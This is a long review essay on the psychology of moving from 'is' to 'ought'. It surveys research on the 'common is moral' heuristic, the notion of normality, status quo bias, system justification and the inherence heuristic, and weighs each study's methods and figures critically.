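People can most easily infer that common behaviour is right when the behaviour is harmless, because they have no other reason to approve or disapprove of it. In *Children's Evaluations of Resource Allocation in the Context of Group Norms*, Cooley and Killen studied sharing, where children could also consider fairness. They asked 73 children aged 3 to 6 about members who broke their group's custom of sharing resources equally or unequally. Most of the children disapproved of a member who wanted unequal shares, even when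 that would have benefited the group, and they explained this by fairness. That member had also broken a group norm, so the disapproval alone doesn't show whether the children objected to the unfairness or to the broken norm. Their explanations suggest that even very young children have grounds for judging behaviour other than what the group does.

### Selfishness in a public goods game

*The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) gave this inference its popular name. The paper reports nine experiments with adults, testing a heuristic, or mental shortcut, by which the more common a behaviour is, the more moral it seems.

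Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) describes the main procedure. Participants watched other people play a public goods game, in which each player receives money and decides how much to keep and how much to invest for the whole group's benefit. The researchers varied whether most players invested or kept their money. After every round, participants judged how right or wrong the choices were and whether the players deserved a fine.

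Participants thought altruism was more moral than selfishness, but they judged either behaviour more moral, and less deserving of a fine, when the majority did it. How common selfishness was affected both their ratings and their willingness to spend their own money to punish it.

Judging selfishness less harshly when it is common could be reasonable, because someone who contributes when few others do ends up with less than most of the group. Suppose four players have 10 coins each, and any coins they invest are doubled and split equally among all four. If three players invest everything and one keeps everything, the investors end with 15 coins each and the keeper with 25. The keeper has taken advantage of them. If three players keep everything and one invests everything, the keepers end with 15 each and the investor with 5. Here, keeping one's coins looks more like self-protection, and a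 fair-minded observer might well forgive it.

That argument can't explain the results for altruism. The lone investor in a selfish group gives up the most compared with the others, so an observer who considered the stakes should admire that player more. Participants instead rated altruism as less moral when it was rare, as we would expect if people infer that behaviour is right because it is common.

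A later preprint, *Common Actions Normalize Inequality in Third-party Morality*, reports three experiments with 905 people that varied how common an action was and how much inequality it produced. Participants judged the same difference in payoffs less harshly, and were less inclined to punish it, when it came from a common action than when it came from a rare one. The researchers then used computer simulations to study how such judgments would affect a society. Inferring that common actions are right helped keep cooperation stable, but it often left the group worse off because it weakened people's objections to inequality. How far these results apply to real societies depends on how well the simulated agents resemble people.

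Even when the payoffs are held equal, people could sensibly judge a behaviour more harshly when it is rare, because someone who takes a large share when nobody else does is probably greedier than someone who takes it because everybody does. Participants may be judging the person's character as much as the rightness of the act. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas asked participants to judge characters who engaged in the behaviour, which might help to explain why they found an effect of frequency on moral judgments where Deutchman and colleagues found little. Researchers could ask separately whether the act was wrong and how much participants blame the person. If frequency affected only the answers about blame, the evidence that people infer rightness from commonness would be much weaker.

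### Thirty-one countries

Laboratory games provide little evidence about how people judge misconduct outside the laboratory. In *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2021) used European Values Study responses from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries. Respondents rated how frequent and how justified eight questionable behaviours were, including cheating on taxes and having casual sex.

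The researchers looked for a link between how common people think a behaviour is and how justified they find it. They compared people to see whether those who think tax cheating is widespread find it more justified than those who think it is rare. They also compared each person's answers about different behaviours, to see whether someone who thinks casual sex is more common than tax cheating also finds casual sex more justified. Both comparisons tended to show a positive link.

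The survey is large and varied, but it can't show that perceived frequency changes moral judgment. People who cheat on their taxes, for example, may find the practice justified and also assume that everyone else cheats. The link within each person's answers could also arise without any bias. People mostly avoid acts they think are seriously wrong, so those acts are rarer than mildly wrong ones, and a respondent with accurate beliefs about frequency and wrongness would tend to rate more common acts as less wrong.

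Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues also found somewhat stronger links among less religious people. They had predicted this because less religious people are less likely to take their moral judgments from religious authorities and might therefore rely more on what others do. The result fits the idea that commonness matters most when people have no other guide, though religious and non-religious people differ in many other ways.

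### "Normal" as a mixture of average and ideal

The word "normal" can mean that something is usual or that there is nothing wrong with it, so it may help people to go, without noticing, from thinking a behaviour is common to thinking it is right. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe argue in *Normality* (2017) that people also combine these ideas in their thinking. They propose that people have a single notion of what is normal, which combines what they think is average with what they think is ideal.

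Bear and Knobe asked 92 adults about 20 quantities. Each person gave either the average amount, the ideal amount or a normal amount. People guessed that the average person watches 4.00 hours of television a day and that the ideal is 2.34 hours. The normal amount, according to the people who answered that question, was 3.03 hours, a little over halfway from the average to the ideal:

(4.00 − 3.03) / (4.00 − 2.34) ≈ 0.58

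People seem to think it is normal to watch less television than they believe people actually watch. The amount judged normal fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, whereas chance would put about a third of them there. Across all 20, averages predicted the amounts judged normal about twice as strongly as ideals did.

These are correlations between group averages, so Bear and Knobe ran a further experiment with an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar". Participants saw 100 stagnars of different lengths for one second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one worked. The researchers varied the average length, and chose at random for each participant which length earned the best grades. When participants then adjusted a slider to make a normal stagnar, both the average length and the best length influenced their answers. When other participants made an average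 stagnar, their answers did not shift towards the best length.

The comparison with "average" shows that the ideal enters into what people call normal, and isn't just distorting their memory of the lengths. But it also shows that people can keep frequency and quality apart when asked only about frequency. In *Caught in the normalisation trap*, a newspaper article about their research, Bear and Knobe accept that people can do this but think it takes discipline and is the exception.

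Bear and Knobe's experiments show that values influence what people count as normal. Inferring that something is right because it is common goes in the other direction. If people's notion of normality mixes what is common with what is good, it could lead them to make this inference. Someone might hear that most people do a thing, conclude that it is normal, and then take "normal" to mean acceptable. The experiments provide good evidence for the mixed notion, but they did not test whether people go on to approve of what they have come to consider normal.

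### Common wrongs and rare virtues

Some behaviour is common yet almost universally condemned. Bear and Knobe's participants guessed that 35% of students cheat on an exam, thought the ideal was 3.5%, and put the normal figure at 16%. For bullying in middle school, however, their normal figure (27.3%) was almost the same as their estimate of the average (27.6%), although their ideal was only 2.3%. Participants presumably took "normal" to mean "usual" here, rather than tolerating bullying, so even this word doesn't always mix fact and value.

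For reading, by contrast, participants thought that people ideally read 26 books a year, but that the average and the normal number were both about 10. Someone who reads 26 is unusual and, by the participants' own standards, admirable. About 30 people answered each version of each question, so single items like these are more illustrations than findings.

Such cases refute the bridge premise "whatever most people do is right", but not the psychological claim that people judge a behaviour more favourably when it is common. A teacher who learns that most of the class cheated can still condemn cheating, but a little less than before. In the public goods game, participants judged selfishness more moral when it was common, but still thought altruism better.

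Rare virtues seem harder to explain. Few people give a kidney to a stranger, and we admire those who do partly because so few would. But we mostly admire the donor, whose sacrifice shows unusual generosity. Whether giving a kidney is right is a separate question, and an observer might well feel surer that it is right if it were common. "How moral is this?" is a poor question for studying heroism because it could refer to the donor's character or to the rightness of the act.

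Commonness most clearly fails to produce approval when the behaviour is harmful. When Deutchman and colleagues asked about stealing a co-worker's lunch, people's own moral ratings fell slightly on the second reading, whether they had learned that the theft was rare or common. For unfair and unconventional behaviour, ratings rose after the 80% figure and fell after the 20% figure. The overall effect was almost zero because these small changes went in opposite directions. Participants still inferred that other people approved more of common harms, so learning that a harm is common seems mainly to lower people's opinion of others.

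The harms were also minor. The nastiest scenarios involved mocking someone to their face and starting a cruel rumour, so the experiments provide little evidence about violence. The torture study is closer to violence, but it varied the age of the practice rather than how common it was.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri offers an explanation for why harm is different. On her theory, people follow social norms on the condition that others follow them and expect them to do so, but they hold moral norms and personal preferences whatever others do. Learning how common a behaviour is should then matter more for conventions and fairness than for harm or personal preferences. Deutchman and colleagues found this pattern in people's own moral judgments. The gap between the 80% and 20% groups was 6.3 points wider for conventions than for harm, and 3.3 points wider for fairness than for harm. The results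 for perceived approval fit the theory less well, since frequency affected it about as much for preferences as for fairness. This does little damage to the theory, because the number of people who wear socks with sandals is good evidence of whether people approve of it, even for someone who ignores others when choosing what to wear.

People have some good reason to give more weight to how common a behaviour is when they judge conventions than when they judge harmful acts. Keeping to one side of a busy staircase is right largely because others do it, but stealing a colleague's lunch leaves the colleague just as hungry however common such theft is in the office.

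Learning that a behaviour is common can also fail to change people's minds because they already knew it. In the same experiments, people who had already thought a behaviour common raised their estimate of its approval less after reading the 80% figure. Almost everyone knows that people lie, so their judgement of lying probably already includes any leniency its frequency produces, and another report that lying is common gives them little reason to change that judgement.

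## Favouring what is already in place

Status quo bias often shows only in what people choose, whereas existence bias, longevity bias and the commonness inference concern what people think of a thing. A person can keep an option without thinking well of it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, describe a survey of American academics who split their pension contributions between a bond fund and a stock fund. Almost all knew that they could change the split every year at no cost. Only one in three thought their original split had been an informed choice, and one in four called it a guess. Very few had a particular reason for leaving it unchanged.

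An academic who sticks with a guess about how to split their contributions favours the current split, but may not think it is a good one. They make an is-to-ought inference only if they go from "this is how I split my contributions" to "this is how I should split them". People may keep what they have out of habit or caution, so experiments on choice are only indirect evidence about that inference.

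### One inheritance, two wordings

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA, a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and must choose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, Treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the neutral wording, the student inherits a large sum that is not yet invested. In the status quo wording, the great-uncle had already invested much of the money in one of the four, such as the moderate-risk company, and the student decides whether to leave it there. This wording adds that taxes and broker's fees on any change would be insignificant.

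The status quo wording had four versions, one for each investment, and each student saw only one version of the question. The table shows how many chose each investment.

| Investment | When the uncle already held it | In the neutral wording | When the uncle held another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
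| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Each of the four investments was most popular when the uncle already held it. The groups were small, though, and only the result for municipal bonds was statistically significant on its own. The main evidence for status quo bias comes from the questionnaire as a whole. Of the 66 options in its main questions, 46 were most popular as the current option, less popular in the neutral wording and least popular when something else was current. About 11 would fall in that order by chance.

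Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results in two equations:

share choosing an option when it is current = 0.17 + 0.83 × its neutral share

share choosing it when another option is current = 0.83 × its neutral share

These numbers would result if 17% of people chose whatever was current and the other 83% ignored the label. If four equally popular candidates stood for office and one already held it, the equations would give the incumbent about 38% of the vote and each challenger about 21%. Samuelson and Zeckhauser offer the election as a metaphor, not a forecast. When they discussed the results with the students afterwards, most students accepted that people in general behaved this way but were slightly sceptical that they did so themselves.

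### The 2021 replication

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions in two preregistered experiments with American adults recruited online. The original groups were so small that, even if the true effects were as large as those observed, the original tests would have detected them only 57% of the time on average. In the first new experiment, 311 people answered two of the questions. In the second, a year later, 316 people answered all four. Participants had to identify the current option correctly before they could choose.

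Xiao and colleagues measured the effects with Cohen's h, which compares two percentages, p₁ and p₂, written as proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The usual rule of thumb for small, medium and large values of h is the same as for d. If 25% of people choose an option when a different one is already in place, and 46% choose it when it is already in place, h is about 0.44.

That was the smallest effect for any option in the strongest scenario, in which a safety commission divides its budget between cars and highways. In the second experiment, the smallest was 0.46. When people chose between jobs at four colleges, h ranged from 0.27 to 0.75, and for the inheritance it ranged from 0.16 to 0.47. Xiao and colleagues count all three scenarios as successful replications. The inheritance scenario is the weakest, since the effect was not statistically significant for either company's shares.

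The fourth scenario mostly failed to replicate. In it, people imagine that they have ordered a station wagon and must choose its colour after the dealer phones to say that one is available in a particular colour. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had found a bias for every colour, with effect sizes (h) of at least 0.45. In the replication, no colour showed a reliable bias in both experiments, and in the second, fewer people chose silver blue when it was the colour on offer. Xiao and colleagues conclude that status quo bias is real but that researchers should be careful about calling it pervasive.

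### The same street, planned or built

Experiments in which people rate an option come closer to an is-to-ought inference. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (Andersson, Timmons and colleagues, 2025) described a town with a one-way main street, cycle lanes on both sides and a square for pedestrians only. Some participants read that the town already had this layout, and others that it was a proposal. Everyone rated the layout itself, not the decision to build it, from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like).

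In the first experiment, 800 adults gave a street layout an average rating of 5.47 when it was already in place and 4.68 when it was only planned. Fewer than 10% disliked the existing layout, compared with almost 25% for the planned one. Andersson and colleagues repeated the comparison three times and found a gap each time. Their pooled estimate of the gap, from about 1,150 people in each group, is d = 0.49. Ratings depended less on whether someone drove or cycled than on whether the street was already built.

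This is strong evidence that being in place affects how much people like something, but the two descriptions also differed in other ways. Readers of the plan learned that parking spaces outside shops "would be turned into bike parking facilities", while readers of the existing layout learned only that the bike parking was there. Anyone who considers car parking will give it more thought after reading the plan, and may also rate the layout lower because of months of roadworks, despite the instruction to rate only the result. A fairer comparison would tell both groups what the street looked like before.

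Andersson and colleagues favour Query Theory, which holds that people form an opinion by asking themselves questions in turn, and that the first answers crowd out later ones. People first ask what is good about something they already have, but first ask what could go wrong with a proposal. In the third experiment, participants listed their thoughts about the layout. Of those who read that it existed, 79% put positive thoughts first or listed nothing negative, compared with 56% of those who read that it was planned.

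However, the participants listed these thoughts after giving their rating. A person who has just given a layout 3 out of 7 will naturally begin with its faults, so the opinion may have shaped the order of the thoughts rather than resulted from it. When Andersson and colleagues adjusted for the rating, the difference between the groups shrank to about a third of its size and could have been due to chance.

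### Costs, losses and regret

The most ordinary reason to keep what one has is the cost of switching. If that fully explained the bias, the bias would vanish whenever change was free. It did not vanish in the inheritance scenario, where the wording ruled out any significant cost. People may still have imagined costs, particularly when choosing a job, since a new college means a new home and new colleagues. The wagon scenario fits this explanation well because the buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer. But it also differs from the others in that most people know which colours they like, and the dealer, not the buyer, had picked the colour on offer. With so many differences, the scenario cannot show which one mattered.

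People may also assume that the current option is there for a reason. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concede this possibility for the safety budget, where readers had almost no other information. Someone who reasons this way is making a cautious is-to-ought inference, because they treat an existing budget as evidence that somebody thought about it.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, attribute the bias to loss aversion. Suppose that switching brings a gain G in one respect and a loss L in another, and that a person counts losses λ times as heavily as gains. They will switch only if

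G > λ × L

If the two options are equally good, G equals L. With λ = 2, the person will stay with whichever option they started with, and will switch only if the gain is more than twice the loss. They need not think that the current option is better in itself, and would have kept the other one if they had started with it.

In one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, students imagined running a firm that could move between an older office building and a newer, better-located one, with all moving expenses paid. On average, they demanded a rent cut of 22% to move from the newer building to the older one, but would accept a rise of only about 10%, on the same scale, to move the other way. The buildings were the same in both cases, but the difference between them seemed to be worth more than twice as much to people who would be giving up the better one.

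Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought loss aversion could not fully explain the bias, because they also found it in questions that never mentioned gains or losses, such as the one about the safety budget. Yet in the status quo wording that Xiao and colleagues reprint, the alternatives to keeping the budget describe both a loss and a gain, as in "Decrease auto program by 10% and raise highway program by like amount". The current option, "Maintain present budget amounts", is also much easier to read. So although the safety budget scenario showed the most reliable bias in the replication, it is poor evidence that people favour the current option even when nobody draws their attention to a loss.

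Better evidence comes from people with no personal stake. In the council election study by Blanchar and colleagues, students in Fayetteville, Arkansas, favoured whichever candidate they believed was the incumbent. Some read that the election was in Fayetteville and others that it was in Bloomington, Indiana. If they favoured the incumbent because they feared losing something themselves, the effect should have been weaker for Bloomington. It was about the same for both cities, although 111 students are too few to rule out a modest difference.

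Andersson and colleagues measured how loss-averse each person was in general, and how much they disliked change and uncertainty. People who scored high on any of these showed the same gap between planned and existing streets as everyone else, which is some evidence against all three explanations. But a questionnaire about losses in general may not predict how strongly someone will feel about losing a parking space.

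People may also stick with the status quo to avoid regret. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give the example of parents who would never leave a baby asleep at home for a 15-minute errand, but who happily take the baby in the car, which is arguably far more dangerous. If the house burned down they would never forgive themselves, whereas a car accident would feel more like bad luck. Regret should matter most when people will find out how the alternative would have turned out, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser say is true of investments and jobs but not of the safety budget. Since Xiao and colleagues found the strongest bias in the budget question, regret can't be the main cause there.

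### Acting and leaving alone

Status quo bias is easy to confuse with omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting, because many changes require someone to act. Suppose a vaccine would kill 5 children in a million through side effects and save 10 who would otherwise die of the disease. A parent who refuses it because causing a death seems worse than allowing one shows omission bias, but may not favour the current state of affairs.

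Status quo bias and omission bias can favour opposite choices. For example, a council may have closed a market street to cars on Sundays, with the closure due to lapse next month unless the council votes to renew it. Status quo bias will lead people to support renewal. Omission bias, which makes harm caused by acting seem worse than harm caused by not acting, will lead them to worry more about the shops that renewal might hurt than about the pedestrians who will suffer if the closure lapses.

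Omission bias can't easily explain the election result, because voting for an incumbent takes as much action as voting for a challenger. It also doesn't explain why people preferred a street that was already built, since they were only rating it. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that status quo bias and omission bias operate independently, and warn against using the terms interchangeably. In everyday life the two biases usually favour the same option, because doing nothing is the normal way to keep things as they are.

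### Defending one's own society

Unlike the explanations so far, system justification theory requires people to want the current arrangement to be good. It holds that people are motivated to see their own society as fair, even when it treats them badly. In 2009 the psychologist Aaron Kay and colleagues applied the theory to the step from "is" to "ought", proposing that this motive leads people to see the way things are as the way they should be. They called this injunctification and reported four experiments on it, covering political power, public funding and the number of women in politics and business. *System justification* (Friesen, Laurin and colleagues, 2018), a review that Kay co-wrote, presents injunctification as direct evidence of the tendency to see one's own society as fair.

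Unlike simple existence bias, the theory predicts that strengthening someone's motive to defend the system will make them approve more of whatever they believe the system is like, whether equal or unequal. Justin Friesen, who co-wrote the 2009 paper, tested this in a thesis, *Women and (dis)interest in government* (Friesen, 2009). He heightened the motive in some of 64 female students and told them that there were either many or few women in federal politics. Students with the heightened motive who read that there were many expressed more egalitarian attitudes than the other groups. In a second experiment, with 90 female students, those with the heightened motive who read that there would soon be many women in politics became more interested in politics themselves.

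The motive favoured equality when equality was the stated fact, which supports the theory by showing that system justification is not just conservatism. But if Friesen divided the 64 students evenly among four conditions, each had only 16, which is too few for a precise estimate. Interest in politics is also quite different from a judgment about how many women there ought to be.

Some other attempts to trigger the motive have failed. *Environmental threat in France* reports two studies in which messages about environmental threat did not make people defend the system more. The researchers had not checked whether the messages made anyone feel threatened, and most participants were young women who leaned slightly left, so the theory may still hold.

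*Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* is a greater problem for the theory, because it closely repeated an earlier supportive experiment and largely failed to find the same result. On average, its participants did not endorse system-justifying beliefs. In *To change, but not to preserve!*, people whose sense of personal control was threatened conformed more to their group's norms when those norms favoured change, but not when they favoured the status quo. A related theory had predicted that such people would cling to existing structures.

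There is also a theoretical objection to system justification theory, which predicts that people defend the system most when they are weakly attached to their own interests and group. The theory explains this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. *The System Justification Conundrum* points out that people feel dissonance only about things that matter to them. Members of a disadvantaged group who care little about the group should therefore feel little conflict when society treats it badly, and have less need to tell themselves that society is fair.

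The motive may still affect some people in some situations, but it does not explain why Americans viewed the Indian caste system more favourably after learning that it was old, or why students in Arkansas preferred an incumbent in Indiana.

### A higher bar for change

People may hold an argument for changing a rule to a higher standard than an equally good argument for keeping it. Blanchar and colleagues tested this by asking how much justification people demand. In their degree study, students rated statements such as "Strong reasons would be needed to use the requirement of 32 credit hours" from 1 to 9, and then did the same for 38 hours. The average was 5.34 for the existing requirement and 6.36 for the change. In the election study, the averages were 4.98 for keeping the incumbent and 6.05 for switching to the challenger. In a third study, of 130 students, they were 4.74 for keeping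 a city's law on billboards and 5.87 for replacing it.

The gap is about one point every time, although the topics have little in common. Combining these studies with four smaller ones gives d = 0.69 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.81), from seven samples and 535 people. The researchers included every sample they had collected, so they can't have left out the failures. However, they preregistered none of the studies, and all the participants were American students. They also asked each student about both options together, which may have prompted students to distinguish between options they would otherwise have judged the same.

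In the degree study, adapted from the 2009 work on existence bias, students did not on average prefer whatever was in place, unlike the students in the other two studies. This suggests that a group can hold a change to a higher standard without thinking that the existing rule is better. The students' bridge premise seems to have been something like "a rule should stay unless there is a strong reason to change it", which is weaker than "a rule is good because it is in place".

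Preference may still matter despite the null result. Students who liked the current requirement more also set a more lopsided bar (r = .29), and across all seven samples the correlation was .39. The study was also small, so it could have missed a modest preference. The safest conclusion is that the higher bar appears more consistently than a preference for what is already in place.

Blanchar and colleagues also studied which questions people ask. In the election study, students picked five questions from a list of twelve, six about each candidate. On average, they chose 2.88 about the challenger and 2.12 about the incumbent. They did not tend to pick flattering questions about the incumbent and unflattering ones about the challenger, which people would do if they only wanted to confirm a preference. Across five samples, the tendency to ask more about the alternative was very large (d = 1.17).

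The researchers interpret this as scrutiny of the newcomer. It could equally be ordinary curiosity, since voters can see what an incumbent has done but have to guess about a challenger. They report that students who set a higher standard for the challenger asked more questions about him, which would support scrutiny, but the correlation in their table has the opposite sign (r = −.30). Until this discrepancy is resolved, the link between standards and questions is weak evidence.

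The billboard study comes closest to showing how people judge an argument. Some students learned that the city allowed billboards, and others learned that it banned them. They then saw a table of evidence in eight categories. For some students, four categories supported the current law, two supported the alternative and two were neutral. For others, this balance was reversed, and for the rest the evidence was evenly split. Everyone rated, from 1 to 9, how far the current law met the requirements for keeping it and how far the alternative met the requirements for switching to it.

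| Balance of evidence | Justification for keeping the law | Justification for changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the current law | 6.23 | 4.19 |
| Evenly split | 5.95 | 4.95 |
| Favours the alternative | 4.89 | 5.28 |

When the evidence favoured the current law, students saw a clear case for keeping it. When equally strong evidence favoured the alternative, they saw about as much justification for keeping the law as for changing it; the gap of 0.39 points could easily be chance. They treated evenly split evidence as a reason to keep the law. Their own preferences followed a similar pattern. They supported whichever law was in place after seeing split evidence, but no longer favoured either option after seeing evidence for the alternative.

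Blanchar and colleagues call this biased interpretation of evidence, but their question does not establish that. They asked whether the evidence met "the requirements needed", not which way it pointed. A student who thinks that changing a law requires more evidence will answer differently for the two laws even if they read the table accurately. Whether the students were biased then depends on whether the higher requirement is reasonable. To some extent it is, because a new billboard law means work for officials and expense for businesses. The study does not show how much of the gap these burdens would justify. It also used a table of evidence, so applying the result to written moral arguments is an extrapolation.

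It is also unclear whether people raise the bar for change or lower it for what exists. Blanchar and colleagues told a third group in the degree study about a new programme that had no requirement yet. These students set a bar of 5.56, close to the 5.34 for an existing requirement and well below the 6.36 for a change. The researchers concluded that people raise the bar for change. But they had also told this group that other programmes at the university already used both 32 and 38 hours, and they acknowledge that the students may have seen both options as versions of the status quo. A better comparison would use two requirements that no programme had tried. If students set a bar of about 6.4 for both, that would suggest people lower the bar for existing rules.

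## Explaining patterns by built-in features

Cimpian and Salomon, in *The inherence heuristic* (2014), argue that when people explain a pattern by the built-in features of the things in it, the pattern comes to seem right. For example, someone who thinks people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful might conclude that roses are the right gift. This way of explaining patterns, the inherence heuristic, could lead people to approve of the existing order even if they have no wish to find it good.

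### From roses to "should"

According to a podcast that Tworek and Cimpian cite, people give roses on Valentine's Day largely for commercial reasons. As the holiday became popular, businesses needed a flower they could import in bulk from countries with a milder February. Few people know this, so most who wonder about the custom have to work out an answer on the spot.

People first search memory for anything relevant. Cimpian and Salomon call this search the "mental shotgun", a term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. It starts with whatever the person is already thinking about, here roses and Valentine's Day, and mostly brings up lasting features of those things, such as the look and scent of roses. The person also knows that florists sell roses all year, but that fact rarely comes to mind early. Even someone who once heard about the February imports may not recall them, since nothing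 about a rose brings shipping to mind.

A feature is built in, or inherent, if changing it would change the thing itself. The colour and thorns of a rose are inherent, but its price and the shop that sells it are extrinsic.

Next, the person turns the available facts into an explanation, such as that lovers give roses because roses are beautiful and beauty suits romance. This is easy with so few facts to fit together, and the person doesn't notice that anything is missing. Checking would take effort, so they usually accept the explanation. In effect, they have answered "What is it about roses that makes people give them?" instead of "Why do people give roses?"

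A custom starts to seem necessary when people explain it by built-in features. If people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are perfect for the occasion, it is hard to imagine them choosing anything else. An extrinsic explanation has the opposite effect, because it shows how easily the custom could have been different. If another flower had been easier to import in February, lovers might now give that one.

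Finally, the obvious choice starts to seem like the right one, and the person concludes that people should give roses. Tworek and Cimpian claim only that inherent explanations make these last two steps more likely than extrinsic explanations do.

The early steps have the most support. In experiments that Cimpian and Salomon review, children aged 4 and 5 who heard that boys are really good at an unfamiliar game called gorp often explained this by a trait, such as boys being smart. When they heard that a single boy was good at gorp, they more often said that he had practised a lot. People may explain patterns by inherent features because an accident that explains one case seldom explains thousands. For example, a shop selling out of tulips may explain why one man brings roses, but it can't explain why men across a whole country do.

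Renoux, Goudeau and colleagues found in *The inherence bias in preschoolers' explanations for achievement differences* (2024) that French preschoolers explain classroom differences in much the same way. In a preregistered study of 306 children, they described a pupil whom the teacher calls on more often than the others, and asked why. Judging by the reported test statistic, 175 children named something about the pupil, such as intelligence, and only 28 named something else, such as the teacher liking her. The rest gave no relevant answer. The pupil might well have been clever, so no single answer was a mistake, but the children seldom considered anything else. Cimpian co-wrote the paper, so this isn't an independent check.

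The later steps are more doubtful. The beauty of roses doesn't make the custom necessary, because tulips are beautiful too. Tworek and Cimpian accept this, but argue that people who are reasoning quickly seldom think of alternatives that aren't already in mind. The step from necessary to good is stranger. Ageing is inevitable, but people don't usually approve of it for that reason. To support this step, Tworek and Cimpian cite evidence that people use overlapping mental processes to judge what is possible and what is permissible. In a 1998 experiment that fits this idea, children aged three and a half often denied that a boy would wear a dress, even if he wanted to and didn't know that boys don't wear them. They seemed to treat the custom almost as a law of nature. However, a child can predict that a boy won't wear a dress without thinking it would be wrong.

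Cimpian and Salomon's 2014 article also suggests a shorter route from "is" to "ought", in which the explanation already contains a value judgment. Someone who thinks "people give roses because roses are the ideal flower for lovers" has already judged roses ideal before asking whether the custom is good, so the inference doesn't depend on a sense that the custom is necessary.

On either route, people may be mistaken mainly about the custom's cause rather than its value. A person who approves of giving roses because roses are beautiful has named a real merit, whatever the custom's history. The danger is greater when people invent a merit to explain a pattern. Cimpian and Salomon imagine a society that routinely hangs suspected thieves. A member of that society might suppose that hanging is common because its severity fits the crime, and therefore come to think it just. Inherent explanations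 can also be correct, as when people say that heavy clothes are common in winter because of the cold.

### Five studies of pizza, sweaters and birthday cakes

Tworek and Cimpian tested whether inherent explanations lead to approval in five studies of 629 people.

| Participants | What Tworek and Cimpian tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 122 adults | Whether people who favour inherent explanations approve more of common habits | r = .30 |
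| 112 adults | Whether this is true of typical behaviour but not of atypical behaviour | Yes |
| 80 children aged 4 to 7 | Whether children who favour inherent explanations approve more of familiar facts | r = .45 |
| 267 adults | Whether reading extrinsic explanations lowers approval of common habits | Yes, d = 0.27 |
| 48 children aged 4 to 7 | Whether an extrinsic explanation of a fact lowers approval of it | Yes, d = 0.36 |

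The 122 adults who rated pizza, driving to work and four other habits also rated their agreement with 15 inherent explanations of other customs, for example that black suits funerals because its darkness conveys how people feel there. A student later repeated this study with 74 adults and found a correlation of .18 between the two sets of ratings, which could have been due to chance. A sample that size would detect a true correlation of .30 only about three times in four, so the result weakens the evidence for the original finding but does not refute it.

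A correlation of this kind could also come from people who agree with whatever they read. Tworek and Cimpian addressed this with the study that paired roses with sweaters. Each of the 112 adults read about six typical and six atypical behaviours, then rated from 0 to 100 whether people should do each one and whether doing it is right. Participants now also rated an extrinsic explanation beside each inherent one, and their explanation score was the difference between the two, so agreeing with everything would no longer raise it.

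For each extra point of preference for inherent explanations, approval of typical behaviours rose by 1.45 points. Approval of atypical behaviours fell by 0.98 points, but this fall could be due to chance. The main result is the difference between these two slopes, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .004). It held after the researchers adjusted for education, political views and scores on a test of how readily people question their first answer. The effect is modest. Someone one standard deviation above average in their preference for inherent explanations would rate giving roses only about 5 points higher than someone one standard deviation below average.

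Tworek's master's thesis, *Toward a mechanistic understanding of the tendency to infer ought from is* (2015), reports four studies of 517 people, exactly 112 fewer than the published paper. Tworek and Cimpian therefore probably added the comparison with atypical behaviour later. They also repeated it in a preregistered study of 168 adults, where the difference between the slopes was larger (3.20 points, against 2.44). This time, people who favoured inherent explanations also rated atypical behaviour reliably lower, as if giving a sweater were wrong and not just unusual.

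In a note, Tworek and Cimpian report another study in which the typical and atypical behaviours differed less in how common they were, and the link between explanations and approval was no stronger for typical behaviour. The effect may be limited to nearly universal customs. Or the atypical behaviours may still have been common enough that participants explained both kinds by built-in features and approved of both, which would also remove the difference. To find out, researchers would need to vary how common a single behaviour is in several steps, from rare to universal.

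Tworek and Cimpian read the 80 children a mock newspaper with facts such as that money is green. They asked whether each fact was good, whether it was how things should be, and whether it would be bad if things were different. To measure inherent explanations, they asked about other facts, for instance whether birthday cakes have candles "just because they are birthday cakes". The link between inherent explanations and ought judgments was stronger than in adults, but the two measures overlap. One explanation question was whether it would be "okay" to stop putting candles on cakes if everybody wanted to, and a child who says no is partly judging what people ought to do. The link remained when the researchers used only the question about explanations, which makes the overlap less of a problem.

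The adult measure has a similar difficulty. Tworek and Cimpian describe its statements as free of evaluative language, but several name a benefit. One is that people drink orange juice at breakfast because its refreshing smell helps them wake up, and another is that toothpaste is flavored with mint because mint gives a clean feeling. People who agree with these statements may simply be inclined to think that customs have benefits. People with that inclination would probably also approve more of pizza and roses, whether or not they tend to explain things by built-in features.

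### Changing the explanation

Adults read a mock questionnaire that said florists' advertising had made flowers popular gifts. Their preference for inherent explanations then fell by about half a standard deviation, but their approval of common habits, such as eating pizza and drinking coffee, fell by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The questionnaire hadn't explained those habits.

The effect's spread to other topics is striking, but it also makes the effect harder to interpret. Tworek and Cimpian note that the questionnaire works partly by making people more analytical. In earlier research, people who had filled it in were less inclined to rely on intuition when explaining things. Participants in this study may have answered more cautiously about pizza because they had become more sceptical in general. The explanations were also rather cynical. Reading that advertisers are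 behind a custom could lower a person's opinion of customs even if they had never explained one by its built-in features.

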